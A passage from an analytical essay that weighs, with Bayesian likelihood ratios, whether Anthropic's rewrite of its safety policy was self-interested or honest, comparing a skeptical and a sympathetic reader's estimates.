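| Timing | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Different audiences | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Against interest | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Predictions | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Consistent principle | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Open announcement | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Published conditions | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Private records | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Courts' checks | 1.0 | 1.0 |
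| People with little to gain | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Final odds on interest | 11 to 1 | 0.14 to 1 |
| Probability of interest | 92% | 12% |

### Where the two readers part

The readers' final odds differ by a factor of about 80, and their different starting odds account for a factor of 4. The skeptic agrees with Yudkowsky that companies rarely keep expensive promises, while the sympathetic reader gives Anthropic credit for its earlier conduct. If both had started at even odds, they would have ended at 85% and 22%.

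The test of published conditions widens the gap between the two readers by a factor of 2.5, more than any other test. Both think a company driven by interest would rewrite its promise early 60% of the time. The skeptic thinks an honest company would do so only 20% of the time, because it would normally wait for the emergency it had described. The sympathetic reader says 50%, because an honest company that knew it wouldn't keep a promise would want to say so. They disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Rewriting the policy was ordinary maintenance if it was an early draft that everyone expected to change, but defeated its purpose if it was meant to bind the company under pressure that hadn't yet arrived.

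They also disagree about what the endorsements of the change show. The sympathetic reader thinks a rationalization would rarely persuade critics as hostile as Habryka. The skeptic, following Kunda, expects a rationalization to persuade some of them.

No single concession would make the two readers agree. If the skeptic accepted the sympathetic reader's figure for the published conditions, she would still be at 82%. If the sympathetic reader accepted hers, he would rise only to 26%. They are far apart because her ratio is at least as high as his in every row, and small differences multiply. That should worry them both, since someone who leans the same way on nearly all of ten separate questions may be reasoning towards a conclusion too. Someone who started at even odds and used the geometric mean of their two ratios in each row would end at 55%.

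The early drafts and discussions from January 2025 could change both readers' views. If staff argued mainly about whether the thresholds measured danger and whether the safeguards were achievable, the skeptic should become less skeptical. If they began with what the company would lose by pausing and looked for flaws in the thresholds afterwards, the sympathetic reader should become less sympathetic.
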